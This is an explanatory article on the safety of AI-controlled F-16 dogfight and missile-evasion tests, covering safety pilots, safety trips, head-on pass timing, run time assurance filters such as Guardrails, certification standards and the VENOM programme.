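The simplest reading of the 2,000 feet is that the aircraft never came closer than that, which would be four times the distance the training rules require. But Karlen may have meant that they were still pointing at each other at 2,000 feet, in which case they could have passed much closer. Copp reported that the two F-16s on Kendall's flight raced within 1,000 feet of each other.

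Sources also differ on what the count of 21 flights covers. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the X-62A flew 21 AI missions before the dogfights began. Defense News, which covered the same press briefing, counted 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, and The War Zone reported that they took place in three test windows ending that September, so the total probably includes the dogfights.

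If so, the AI probably made no more than about a dozen flights against the crewed F-16 in 2023. AFRL counted 12 flight tests in December 2022, shared between ACE and its own programme. If all 12 are among the 21 flights, only nine remain for the April and September 2023 test windows. If half belonged to AFRL's programme alone, 15 remain. Each flight may have included many fights. Kendall's flight lasted an hour and included 10 to 12 set-ups.

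*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports over 100,000 lines of "flight-critical software changes" across the 21 flights, or nearly 4,800 lines per flight. This figure counts edits, so it doesn't measure the size of the software or how many of the edits mattered for safety. According to Defense News, the team sometimes loaded new software while the jet was in the air.

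The software can be called "flight-critical" without contradicting the VISTA's engineers, who said in 2001 that the programs in the aircraft's simulation computers were not critical to safe flight. The software moves the controls, so a bad edit could make the aircraft fly badly, but the safety trips and the safety pilot should end the experiment before the aircraft is lost. They protect much less against an edit that makes an agent fly smoothly but too close to its opponent.

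Nobody has published the win/loss ratio, which Breaking Defense reported that officials withheld for "national security" reasons. The closest thing to a result is Kendall's remark about his May 2024 flight, quoted in the title of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are 'Roughly an Even Fight'*. Kendall flew with three versions of the AI against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. A month earlier, Brandon Tseng, co-founder of the AI company Shield AI, had told The War Zone that its fighter agent won 99.9 percent of engagements. Nearly all of those must have been simulated, since few real ones had taken place.

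The score matters less for safety than how close the aircraft came on each pass and how fast they were closing. The programme has not published those distances and speeds either, apart from Karlen's single example.

### No takeovers and no rule violations

Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The AI may still have been disconnected at times, because a safety trip disconnects it without anyone touching the switch. No public account gives the number of trips.

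The statement in Defense News that the two pilots "never had to take over flying" doesn't establish whether any trips occurred. Taken literally, it rules them out, because a trip leaves a pilot flying the aircraft. But officials were describing whether the crew had needed to step in, and a pilot who had taken control after several trips could still truthfully report never having pressed the switch. Gray's account of trips in The Air Current doesn't resolve this, because some or all of them may have happened in earlier projects.

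A speaker in DARPA's video also says that the AI broke no training rules during the campaign. The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* attributes the statement to Valpiani, but The War Zone could not identify the speaker. There is no particular reason to doubt the claim, but how much it shows depends on which limits the team counted and how close the agents came to them.

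The team seems to have used wider limits than the training rules. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a company case study of its X-62A work, lists "knock-it-off" criteria of at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft and at least 10,000 feet of altitude, both double the ordinary limits for daytime dogfights. If crews ended a fight whenever the AI came within 1,000 feet, an agent could have regularly flown too close without ever breaking the 500-foot rule. The number of fights ended for this reason would be more informative than the absence of violations.

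Copp's figure of 1,000 feet for the May 2024 flight is exactly at Shield AI's limit. The figure may be rounded, or the limit may have changed by then.

### How the rules entered training and software

The agents in the early simulations had not learned the training rules, and their scoring had rewarded head-on attacks, which those rules forbid. In 2021 Shield AI bought Heron Systems, whose agent had won the AlphaDogfight Trials with head-on attacks. For flights against people, the developers had to make agents that would give up a good shot to stay within a limit.

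Shield AI trained its agents in millions of simulated dogfights a day. The best agents moved on to stronger opponents, so they couldn't keep winning by exploiting one weak rival. Fighter pilots helped set the training objectives. The company then tested each agent in a detailed simulation and connected it to real aircraft hardware on the ground before allowing it to fly under supervision.

Before flying, an agent was supposed to kill its opponent in more than 90 percent of the fights it began on the offensive and be killed in fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. Developers also checked how smoothly it moved the controls and how accurately it aimed. Shield AI names "near-zero safety violations" as a top priority alongside these targets. Near zero is a weak standard when the agents fly so many simulated fights. At two million fights a day, one violation per 100,000 would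 still mean 20 violations a day.

Despite these checks, pilots on early test flights found Shield AI's agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They recommended a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the opponent, and the engineers added it to the agent's training.

Shield AI doesn't give the rule, but a simple version would be:

v ≤ r / T

Here v is the closing speed, r is the distance to the opponent and T is a chosen number of seconds. If T is 20 seconds, the agent may close at up to 150 feet per second (about 89 knots) at 3,000 feet, but only 50 feet per second at 1,000 feet. It has to keep slowing down as it approaches, so that it is always at least 20 seconds from the opponent at its current closing speed. If it held 150 feet per second instead, it would have less than seven seconds left at 1,000 feet.

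Limiting closing speed gives the safety pilot more time to notice a bad approach and the AI agent more time to aim. Shield AI reported immediate improvements in precision and safety. The company sells the software and published no measurements, but the improvements are plausible because the pilots had identified a specific fault with an obvious remedy.

The rule cannot help in a head-on pass. With the same T, it would limit an agent 9,000 feet from its opponent to a closing speed of 450 feet per second, about a quarter of the closing speed in Karlen's example. Two fighters flying nose to nose can't slow down that much, so they have to turn to avoid each other.

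Training an agent to respect a limit makes it less likely to break that limit, but doesn't make a breach impossible. Further training might weaken the habit as the agent learns something else, which is a concern when the software changes almost every day. Retraining the agent doesn't weaken a rule in separate software, such as those Johns Hopkins APL put into ADOM, but the rule can prevent a breach only if that software can overrule the agent.

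### Which layer guarded against a mid-air collision

Published accounts conflict on whether the safety trips are part of the AI agents or part of the aircraft. The War Zone describes them as a major element of the agents, with code that defines the permitted flight envelope and helps avoid collisions with the ground or other aircraft. The Air Current describes them as part of the aircraft, keeping it within a safe envelope, and does not mention other aircraft.

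The Air Current is probably right about the term "safety trips". Gray told it that the team had not changed the trips, and engineers were rewriting the agents almost daily, so the trips could hardly have been code inside the agents. Hobbs and colleagues also treat envelope protection and collision avoidance as separate functions. The War Zone seems to have used "safety trips" for all the protective software on board, including the training rules.

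Several things could still have kept the aircraft apart. The agents had learned to avoid other aircraft, and ADOM contained some form of the training rules. Valpiani also mentioned the F-16's history with automatic collision avoidance at the briefing, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the remark as a comparison, not as a statement that the system was active in the dogfights. Even if it was switched on, it may only have been recording, as in Have Raider.

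The newer safety filters were not ready in 2023. Singletary and colleagues flew theirs on the X-62A in September 2024. It limited load factor, altitude and horizontal position, but did not account for other aircraft.

No public source identifies an automatic system that would have disconnected the agent or turned the X-62A away if the other F-16 came too close. Such a system may have existed, as Breaking Defense mentions "fail safes" but doesn't describe them. On the public evidence, the only protection clearly independent of the AI software was the people in the two aircraft.

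### The time budget of a head-on pass

How much the crews could have done depends on the time available. The calculation below assumes a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second) and an exact collision course, with only one aircraft turning away at a constant sideways acceleration of 5 g. The crews did not fly the 2023 tests on collision courses, so these are the margins they would have had if a pass had gone badly wrong.

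From 2,000 feet, the aircraft would collide in 1.14 seconds. The distance an aircraft moves sideways in a time t is:

y = ½at²

At 5 g, a is about 161 feet per second squared, so y is about 104 feet. An F-16 is roughly 33 feet across, so the two aircraft would just miss each other. But this holds only if the aircraft is turning at the full 5 g from the first instant. If it takes one second to respond, it has only 0.14 seconds left to turn and moves about a foot and a half.

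To miss by 500 feet, the aircraft needs more time and has to start much farther away:

| What has to happen before the pass | Time needed | Distance at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft turns at a constant 5 g | 2.5 seconds | 4,390 feet |
| The aircraft takes 1 second to respond, then turns | 3.5 seconds | 6,150 feet |
| A human takes 2 seconds to react, then the aircraft responds and turns | 5.5 seconds | 9,670 feet |

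The one-second response is an assumption, but a reasonable one. The aircraft first has to bank by almost 80 degrees, which takes half a second at a roll rate of 160 degrees per second. Its load factor then takes time to build up. Singletary and colleagues measured a slight delay between the commanded and actual load factor on the X-62A, and they represent it with the equation:

dN/dt = (N_c − N) / τ

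N is the actual load factor, N_c is the commanded one and τ is a time constant. The load factor rises quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches the command. Over a turn of several seconds, the time lost is about the same as with a pure delay of τ seconds, so a τ of half a second would bring the total to one second.

The two seconds allowed for a human to react are also an assumption. In that time, the pilot has to notice the problem, decide to act and move the controls, and a surprised pilot may well need longer.

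If the F-16's pilot turns away at the same moment, the starting distance falls from 9,670 to about 8,380 feet. If only one aircraft turns but the crews accept a miss of 100 feet, it falls to about 7,240 feet. These reductions are limited because the delays account for more than half of the 5.5 seconds, and a sharper turn or a smaller miss doesn't shorten them. If 1,200 miles per hour was the speed of each aircraft rather than their closing speed, every distance in the table doubles.

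The training rule that stops head-on gun attacks within 9,000 feet gives slightly too little room here. A safety pilot who began to react at that distance would miss the other aircraft by about 360 feet, which avoids a collision but breaks the 500-foot rule. The 9,000-foot rule was also meant for a pilot who is already flying and has planned the attack, whereas a safety pilot has to recognize that the AI's plan is wrong.

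A collision course is hard to recognize from 10,000 feet away. At that distance, an F-16 seen from the front looks a little over a third as wide as the full moon, and a pass that will miss by 500 feet differs from a collision course by less than three degrees. The safety pilot could easily see nothing wrong when they need to act.

### What has to be settled before the pass

The most useful protection is therefore a planned offset, which keeps the two flight paths well apart from the start and works even if nobody notices a wrong turn. If the paths are 2,000 feet apart and one aircraft wrongly turns towards the other at 5 g, it needs more than four seconds to come within 500 feet of the other's path. In that time the aircraft close by roughly 7,500 feet. A wrong turn that starts when they are closer than that cannot break the 500-foot rule before they pass.

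The people who design and approve the test must choose the offset. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Test Pilot School students played a major role in designing the dogfights. The test plan must also set the height bands and the distance at which a pass must end if it looks wrong.

The two crews have to agree on which side they will pass and who will go high, and the developers have to make sure the agent follows that agreement. A human pilot can adjust to a late change made by radio, but an agent that cannot process the call will keep flying as it was trained. The crew may then need to disconnect it or select an agent that suits the new plan.

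Before switching on the AI, the safety pilot has to decide how clear a pass must look at about 10,000 feet, and then disconnect the AI if the pass doesn't look that clear. This will sometimes end a pass that would have been safe, but waiting for certainty would use up the time needed to turn away. Between about 9,670 and 6,150 feet, only an automatic system that acts without waiting for the pilot could still turn a collision course into a 500-foot miss.

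## Limiting an AI's commands without disconnecting it, 2024 to 2026

Guardrails, the filter that flew on the X-62A in September 2024, corrects a dangerous command while the controller stays connected, whereas a safety trip ends the test point. Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails to let an aircraft fly right up to a limit without crossing it.

Guardrails is a form of run time assurance, which some engineers see as a way to let a neural network control an aircraft without first proving that the network is safe.

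### Switching and continuous correction

The simplest kind of run time assurance switches between two controllers. A monitor predicts where the aircraft will be one time step later if it obeys the incoming command. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as:

u = u_des, if the predicted state is safe

u = u_b, otherwise

Here u is the command the aircraft receives, u_des is the command the agent or pilot requests, and u_b is the command from a backup controller. If an agent requests a right roll at 40 degrees per second and the backup commands a left roll at 20, the aircraft rolls right at 40 until the last safe moment, then abruptly rolls left. Auto GCAS works in much the same way when it pulls a fighter up.

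The designer also has to decide when the backup should return control to the AI. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), distinguishes latched systems from unlatched ones. A latched system keeps the backup in control until the aircraft meets a release condition. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe again, so an agent that keeps making the same mistake could make the aircraft lurch back and forth across the limit of safe flight.

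Continuous correction changes a command only as much as safety requires. One method solves a small optimization problem at every step, looking for the safe command closest to the desired one:

minimize |u − u_des|², over all safe commands u

If any roll to the right faster than 10 degrees per second would be unsafe, the filter reduces a request for 40 to 10 and leaves a request for 5 unchanged, so the agent keeps as much control as possible. But the filter has to compute which commands are safe at every moment, whereas a switch needs only one manoeuvre that engineers trust.

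Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, designed a switching system that relies on checks in flight, so engineers do not have to verify the backup controller in advance. In simulation, it prevented collisions within groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

### Why engineers would verify the filter instead of the network

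Commercial aircraft have to stay safe despite any failure expected more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly long enough to measure a rate that low, so engineers also check the design. With ordinary software, they specify what each part should do and check the code against that. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, so its parts have no such requirements. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) described neural network controllers as "difficult or impossible to certify" under the US military's airworthiness criteria.

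Run time assurance lets engineers verify a filter, which is easier than verifying an agent that has to win a dogfight. The filter only has to calculate whether a backup manoeuvre would still work, and fly that manoeuvre when necessary. As with the VISTA's safety trips, engineers can replace the agent without verifying the filter again. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues call run time assurance a "near-term certification path".

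They also warn that it is not a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. In a made-up example, a filter fails once in every 10,000 interventions. If an agent needs 100 interventions an hour, the filter will fail about once every 100 hours. If the agent needs only one intervention every 100 hours, the filter will fail about once in a million hours, or 10,000 times less often. Engineers therefore still need to know how often the agent will need an intervention.

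Valpiani noted that no certification route existed, as Breaking Defense also reported in 2024. The dogfights could still go ahead because they were research flights with a safety pilot and automatic trips. Certification matters more when an operator wants to fly such an aircraft routinely, or with nobody on board to take over.

The civil route was still incomplete by December 2026. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ED-324, for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025 they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Covering reinforcement learning, the method that trained the dogfight agents, will take longer. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what the standard lacks for it.

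The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also left reinforcement learning for a later extension of the specifications it proposed in November 2025, which cover networks that learn from data sets, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and automation in which the human may be remote or absent.

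EASA (2026) also told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. It might not be for a safety pilot who has a few seconds to judge a head-on pass.

American research reports have reached similar conclusions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work done between 2021 and 2024, assesses run time assurance among other methods but still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), from a research centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examines a neural network at the highest level of criticality. But lining up with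 a runway is much simpler than dogfighting, and the report is not FAA policy.

The armed forces approve their own aircraft, so they don't have to wait for civil standards. The U.S. Air Force has an airworthiness advisory on adding AI to any of its air systems. On May 29, 2026, the Pentagon published the first new edition of its general airworthiness criteria since 2014. According to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), this edition separates the checks needed before flight testing from those that can come later. AFLCMC, the Air Force centre that manages aircraft programmes, lists "Tailored Airworthiness" and "Risk tolerant flight test" among its practices for the new uncrewed fighters. The Air Force may therefore approve a particular AI-flown aircraft for a particular use well before anyone finishes a general standard.

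### How Guardrails decides when to act

Guardrails starts with a safety function, h, which measures how far the aircraft is from a limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a minimum altitude H_min, it is simply:

h = H − H_min

If the floor is 18,700 feet, an aircraft at 20,000 feet has an h of 1,300. For a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross, the software converts the distance into a measure of the time left before the aircraft reaches it. If there are several limits, h is the smallest of their values.

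Even when h is positive, the aircraft may already be moving too fast to turn away in time, so Guardrails checks whether its backup manoeuvre would still work.

The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction is shorter. The software predicts the aircraft's path over the next T seconds of this turn and finds the lowest value of h along it:

h_I = min { lowest h during the predicted turn, h_b at the end }

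The term h_b checks that the aircraft has completed the turn. The safe set consists of the states in which h_I is zero or more. From any of these states, the aircraft can fly the backup turn without breaking a limit.

If an aircraft flies straight at a geofence at 450 knots and its backup maneuver is a turn at 75 degrees of bank, the turn has a radius of about 4,800 feet. Assuming that rolling into the turn takes two seconds of straight flight, the aircraft travels another 1,500 feet, so it needs about 6,300 feet in all. At 10,000 feet from the fence, it has 3,700 feet to spare. At 5,000 feet, it is still in permitted airspace but outside the safe set, because the backup turn would take it through the fence.

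Predicting one turn is quick, whereas an exact map of every safe state would be very hard to compute for a fighter. The disadvantage is that this method can classify safe states as unsafe. For example, a pilot 5,000 feet from the fence might still avoid it by pulling up steeply and turning back, but the software counts this state as unsafe because the level turn would fail.

The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

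u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup

λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I))

The number β determines how close to the limit the aircraft gets before the backup contributes a large share of the command. Suppose β is 1, the pilot commands a roll of +40 degrees per second towards the fence and the backup commands −20. If the lowest h on the predicted turn is 1, λ is 0.37 and the aircraft receives 0.63 × 40 − 0.37 × 20, or about +18 degrees per second, so it still rolls towards the fence but at less than half the rate the pilot commanded.

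| Lowest h on the predicted turn | λ | Roll command the aircraft receives (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | +37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | +32 |
| 1 | 0.37 | +18 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | +4 |
| 0 | 1 | −20 |

With a β of 3, the pilot would still have 95 percent of the control at an h of 1, so the correction would have to build up over a much shorter distance.

The safety proof depends on the aircraft flying the backup turn at the edge of the safe set, because that turn by definition keeps it in the set. At the edge, λ is 1, so the pilot's command is multiplied by zero and has no effect. In control theory terms, h_I acts as a control barrier function, a measure of safety that some available command can always keep from falling below zero.

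### A level turn under a 4 g limit

The tests included a limit of 4 g, which restricts how steeply the aircraft can bank in its backup turn. In a level turn, the vertical part of the lift has to equal the weight. If φ is the bank angle and N the load factor, then:

N = 1 / cos φ

At 75 degrees the cosine is 0.259, so the turn needs 3.9 g, just under the limit. At 76 degrees it would need 4.1 g.

At 75 degrees of bank, there is very little lift to spare for stopping a descent. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 450 knots with its nose 5 degrees below the horizon, descending at 66 feet per second. A 4 g pull levels it off within about 70 feet at 60 degrees of bank, but takes about 1,900 feet at 75 degrees. An aircraft approaching a fence and an altitude floor together must therefore begin its turn much earlier. Guardrails can allow for this because it calculates the lowest height along the whole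 predicted turn.

### The flights of September 2024

Singletary and colleagues carried out the five flights and 14 test points at Edwards between September 9 and 20, 2024, with a human pilot trying to break the limits.

Instead of using the blending formula, the software in the g test blocked any command below 0.2 g or above 4 g, however hard the pilot pulled. The measured load still went past the limits by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft slightly overshot its commands, which the team's simplified model couldn't do. Setting the command limit a little below the true one would probably solve this. The paper's 100 percent success rate means that every test point counted as a success, even though some measurements exceeded their limits.

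For the altitude test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control, and when the pilot turned away from a limit, the filter quickly restored full control.

The aircraft bobbed gently while the pilot pushed against the floor. As the filter raised the aircraft away from the floor, λ fell, the pilot's downward command became stronger and the aircraft sank again. A stronger correction would reduce the bobbing, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more control. An AI agent might reduce or worsen the oscillation, depending on how it reacts when the aircraft doesn't do what it commanded.

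Guardrails also activated relatively far from the floor. This is inconvenient in a dogfight, where an agent may have good reason to use all the permitted height. The team could make the filter act later by tuning the blend or improving the backup manoeuvre, but this would leave less room for prediction errors.

The geofence tests required the filter to turn the aircraft. In one, the pilot flew straight at the fence. The filter gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence, and held it there while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side. In another, the pilot approached the fence and the altitude floor at the same time. The filter banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g until the pilot took over and ended the test.

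The hardest tests combined the fence, the floor and the g limit. In one, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees and kept the pilot from turning into the fence. The pilot then flew away, regained control and turned hard back towards the fence with the nose dropping. The filter intervened again but still let the pilot pull up from the floor at up to 4 g. In another, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot tried several times to break the limits.

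In some of the tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails doesn't control the throttle, and its simplified equations leave out changes in airspeed. A slower aircraft turns more tightly at the same bank, which helps it avoid a fence. But if it becomes too slow, its wings can't produce the 3.9 g needed to hold a level turn at 75 degrees of bank. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

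Fourteen successes are too few to show that failures are rare, even if the pilot tried hard to defeat the filter. At 95 percent confidence, they are consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in five attempts under the same conditions. The case for safety therefore depends heavily on the mathematical proof, and the flights mainly test whether its assumptions are close enough to reality. Singletary also leads 3Laws, a company that develops safety systems of this kind.

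The paper's introduction mentions supervising AI-based flight controllers, but the tests covered only supervision of a human. Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding other aircraft for future work.

### Avoiding another aircraft in simulation

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* does deal with other aircraft, but only in simulation. Its filter finds the safe command closest to the desired one, instead of blending in a backup turn. The safety function is the distance r between the two aircraft, minus a minimum separation ρ:

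h = r − ρ

The filter limits how fast this margin can shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

In the simulations, γ is 0.1 per second, so the aircraft may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin each second. It can close at up to 400 feet per second with a margin of 4,000 feet, and at up to 100 with a margin of 1,000 feet. This is essentially the rule of thumb that limits an agent's closing speed according to its distance from the opponent, with T set to 10 seconds.

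In the main example, the other aircraft approaches from the right at a closing speed of 400 feet per second, starting 10,000 feet away, which leaves 25 seconds before a collision. An early version of the filter made the controlled aircraft speed up and climb out of the way. But when the researchers tested that version against a geofence, it commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in mid-air. Stopping would have met the filter's mathematical condition, because a stationary aircraft doesn't cross a fence. The filter had no better option because its safety function didn't include the bank angle, so it never commanded the aircraft to roll.

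The researchers then added the rate of turn to the safety function. The improved filter avoided the other aircraft by speeding up, climbing and turning left, and then turned right to stay inside a two-sided geofence. Another version, which sent a safe direction and speed to the existing flight controller, also worked but required larger control movements.

These combined tests used a simple model of an aircraft and an ordinary controller that followed a planned path. The researchers tested a neural network separately, on a detailed model of the X-62A, and only for collision avoidance. Reinforcement learning had taught this network to fly the aircraft with wings level at a given height, heading and speed. The filter successfully steered the simulated X-62A away from one other aircraft. This is encouraging, but a network trained to fly straight and level is much easier to supervise than one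 trained to get behind an opponent.

### What the proofs assume

Both proofs assume a simplified aircraft. The model behind Guardrails treats it as a single point, with no angle of attack and no wind. Over the 12 seconds it takes to roll and turn parallel to the fence in the 450-knot example, a 30-knot wind could carry the aircraft 600 feet closer to the fence than predicted. The software repeats its prediction continuously, so it would detect the error, but it would still need spare distance to correct it. Singletary and colleagues note that similar methods have worked on drones and walking robots despite even simpler models.

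The backup turn also assumes that the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank. In a dogfight, the aircraft may well be upside down when it approaches a limit. The filter would then need a different backup that first rolls the aircraft upright.

The Guardrails proof accounts for the limits of the controls by using a backup turn that the aircraft can fly. The proofs in the simulation study set no limits on the commands, which is partly why one version could command an aircraft to stop in mid-air. The researchers kept the commands reasonable by tuning the filter, so the commands are not guaranteed to stay reasonable in a different encounter.

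The study's most important assumptions for collision avoidance are that the filter always has the other aircraft's exact position and velocity and, in the main example, that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. Under the study's settings, two fighters closing head-on at 900 knots would exceed the basic limit on closing speed once they were about 15,200 feet apart. Even on parallel paths, they would have to pass about 7,600 feet apart to stay within the limit, 15 times the ordinary training minimum.

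Engineers could raise γ to allow closer passes. At about 1.5 per second, the basic limit would let two aircraft pass 500 feet apart. But two aircraft on a collision course wouldn't reach that limit until they were about 1,000 feet apart, two-thirds of a second before impact. A 5 g turn moves an aircraft only about 35 feet sideways in that time. The study's complete filter starts correcting somewhat earlier than this basic limit, but engineers would still have to choose between interrupting ordinary passes and acting too late.

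Singletary and colleagues suggest adding collision avoidance to Guardrails by including the distance between aircraft in h and using an evasive manoeuvre as the backup. The hard part would be finding a safe place for that manoeuvre to end. An aircraft that has turned away from a geofence is safe, at least for the moment, because the geofence doesn't move, but an opponent can follow the aircraft through the turn.

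In a practice fight, one assumption in the proof could be that the human opponent stops manoeuvring or turns away as soon as the filter intervenes. The crews could agree on this beforehand, but the opponent would also have to learn of the intervention immediately. In a head-on pass with a closing speed of 900 knots, the aircraft would get about 1,500 feet closer during a one-second delay.

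## AI control on fleet F-16s and in new kinds of test, 2025 and 2026

There is only one X-62A, so the US Air Force and DARPA have modified six ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to carry AI agents. The programme is called VENOM, for Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model ("Viper" is the F-16's nickname). The US Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* dates the first flights to June 2026, when pilots checked that the jets worked safely with the new equipment. An AI agent first controlled one of the jets in July, and DARPA announced the flight on July 16. According to Svan (2026), a human pilot took off and stood ready to take over, while the agent controlled the jet for most of the flight.

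### The VENOM autonomy kit

The kit connects an AI agent to the F-16's flight controls and sensors, and the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. It includes an auto-throttle, which lets the agent set the thrust as well as move the control surfaces (King, *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*). Without an auto-throttle, an agent closing too fast on another aircraft could turn or climb but not reduce power.

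DARPA says the team did all this without changing the jet's "core software". That probably includes the flight control software, in which case the Air Force can keep using a program it has already checked and flown for years. But the connection to the AI is new, and a fault there could send the flight computer a wrong command that looks like a normal one from a pilot.

Before any flights, engineers planned to connect the kit to an F-16 simulator and confirm that no command from the AI could "break the aircraft or pilot", as King paraphrased Major Trent McMullen of the test squadron. They also planned to study how to keep aggressive manoeuvres within what a pilot's body can stand, because the pilot is the main protection against the AI and cannot intervene after blacking out.

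The agents had been fighting in faster-than-real-time simulations since 2024, at first one against one and later two against two. McMullen said the team could run one scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions varied. If an agent makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 fights on average, 1,000 runs have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one. Simulation can therefore reveal moderately rare faults that a few test flights would almost certainly miss, if the simulated aircraft is realistic enough to produce them.

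### VENOM and VISTA compared

| | X-62A VISTA | VENOM F-16s |
|---|---|---|
| People on board | Two, with the safety pilot usually in the back | One test pilot, on the flight the Air Force described |
| Limits on the AI | Over 200 monitored limits, some tighter than the F-16's own | Commands must stay within aircraft and pilot limits; no values published |
| Manual disconnection | Safety pilot can disengage the AI | Pilot flips a switch |
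| Automatic disconnection | Safety trips | No public document says whether there is an equivalent |
| What the pilot gets back | Normal F-16 controls | Normal F-16 controls |

A lone pilot has to watch the agent, keep track of other aircraft and decide when to take over, work that a crew of two can share. If that pilot loses consciousness, nobody on board can disengage the agent. Auto GCAS might still keep the jet from hitting the ground, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the system stays active while an agent is flying.

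The limits McMullen described may work differently from a safety trip. If a faulty agent kept commanding 12 g, a system that only limits commands would hold the aircraft at its maximum g and leave the agent in control. The pilot might feel only a hard turn and not realize anything was wrong. But unlike a trip, a limit doesn't suddenly give a lone pilot control in the middle of a violent manoeuvre. A test team could reasonably choose limits and a manual switch for agents that have already flown well elsewhere, but the pilot would then have to notice every fault that stayed within the limits.

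Switching off the AI may change a VENOM jet's handling less than the X-62A's. If the agent's commands already go through the standard flight control software, the VENOM jet will respond the same way before and after the switch. The X-62A changes from its simulation system to the normal F-16 control laws. In both aircraft, the pilot takes over at whatever speed, bank and dive angle the agent left.

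On the VISTA, a small motor keeps the safety pilot's throttle lever roughly in step with the engine. It is unclear from published descriptions of the VENOM auto-throttle whether the lever in those jets also moves. If it stayed still while the auto-throttle changed the thrust, the engine could surge or lose power when the pilot took over.

The Air Force presents the two programmes as complementary. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing* describes the X-62A as a "developmental testing sandbox" with 30 years of demonstrated safety protections, and VENOM as a programme for more operational conditions. This suggests that a new agent could sensibly fly on the X-62A first and move to a VENOM jet once its behaviour is better known.

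### Several aircraft at once

The VENOM jets will next serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is developing agents for combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. DARPA's *AIR* states that the agents will fly first on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, described the move from one aircraft to several as the "planned evolution". The work of one contractor, STR, runs through 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025).

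Fighting at long range gives a safety pilot more time to deal with an opponent. Two fighters that are 20 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots need 80 seconds to meet. But aircraft on the same side may fly much closer together, and the number of pairs that could collide grows quickly with the number of aircraft, n:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

Two aircraft make one pair, four make six and eight make 28.

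A disengagement also affects the other aircraft in the group. If two agents are turning their aircraft together and one pilot takes over and levels the wings, the second agent may keep turning towards where the first aircraft would have been. The test team has to decide beforehand whether one disengagement should stop every agent. Stopping them all is simpler, but several pilots must then take control at the same moment, perhaps while their aircraft are close together.

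### Have Remy: dodging simulated missiles

While engineers were modifying the VENOM jets, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, on AI agents that evade missiles. The project, Have Remy, was named after the rat who controls a cook's movements in the film *Ratatouille*, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026).

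The missiles were simulated, and the agents did most of their training in simulation. Engineers randomly varied the simulated conditions, hoping that the real aircraft would fall within the range the agents had learned to handle. They started with dozens of agents and selected at least five for about six live flights in the autumn of 2025, according to Aerospace America. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points in total, or roughly 17 per flight.

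On each flight, a crew of two took off by hand, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew until it dodged the missile, the missile hit it, or the aircraft exceeded its safety parameters. The crew then took over. The Aviationist also reports that test pilots were on board to disengage the agent if necessary. Aerospace America doesn't report how many runs ended because of the safety parameters, or whether the aircraft's safety trips ended them.

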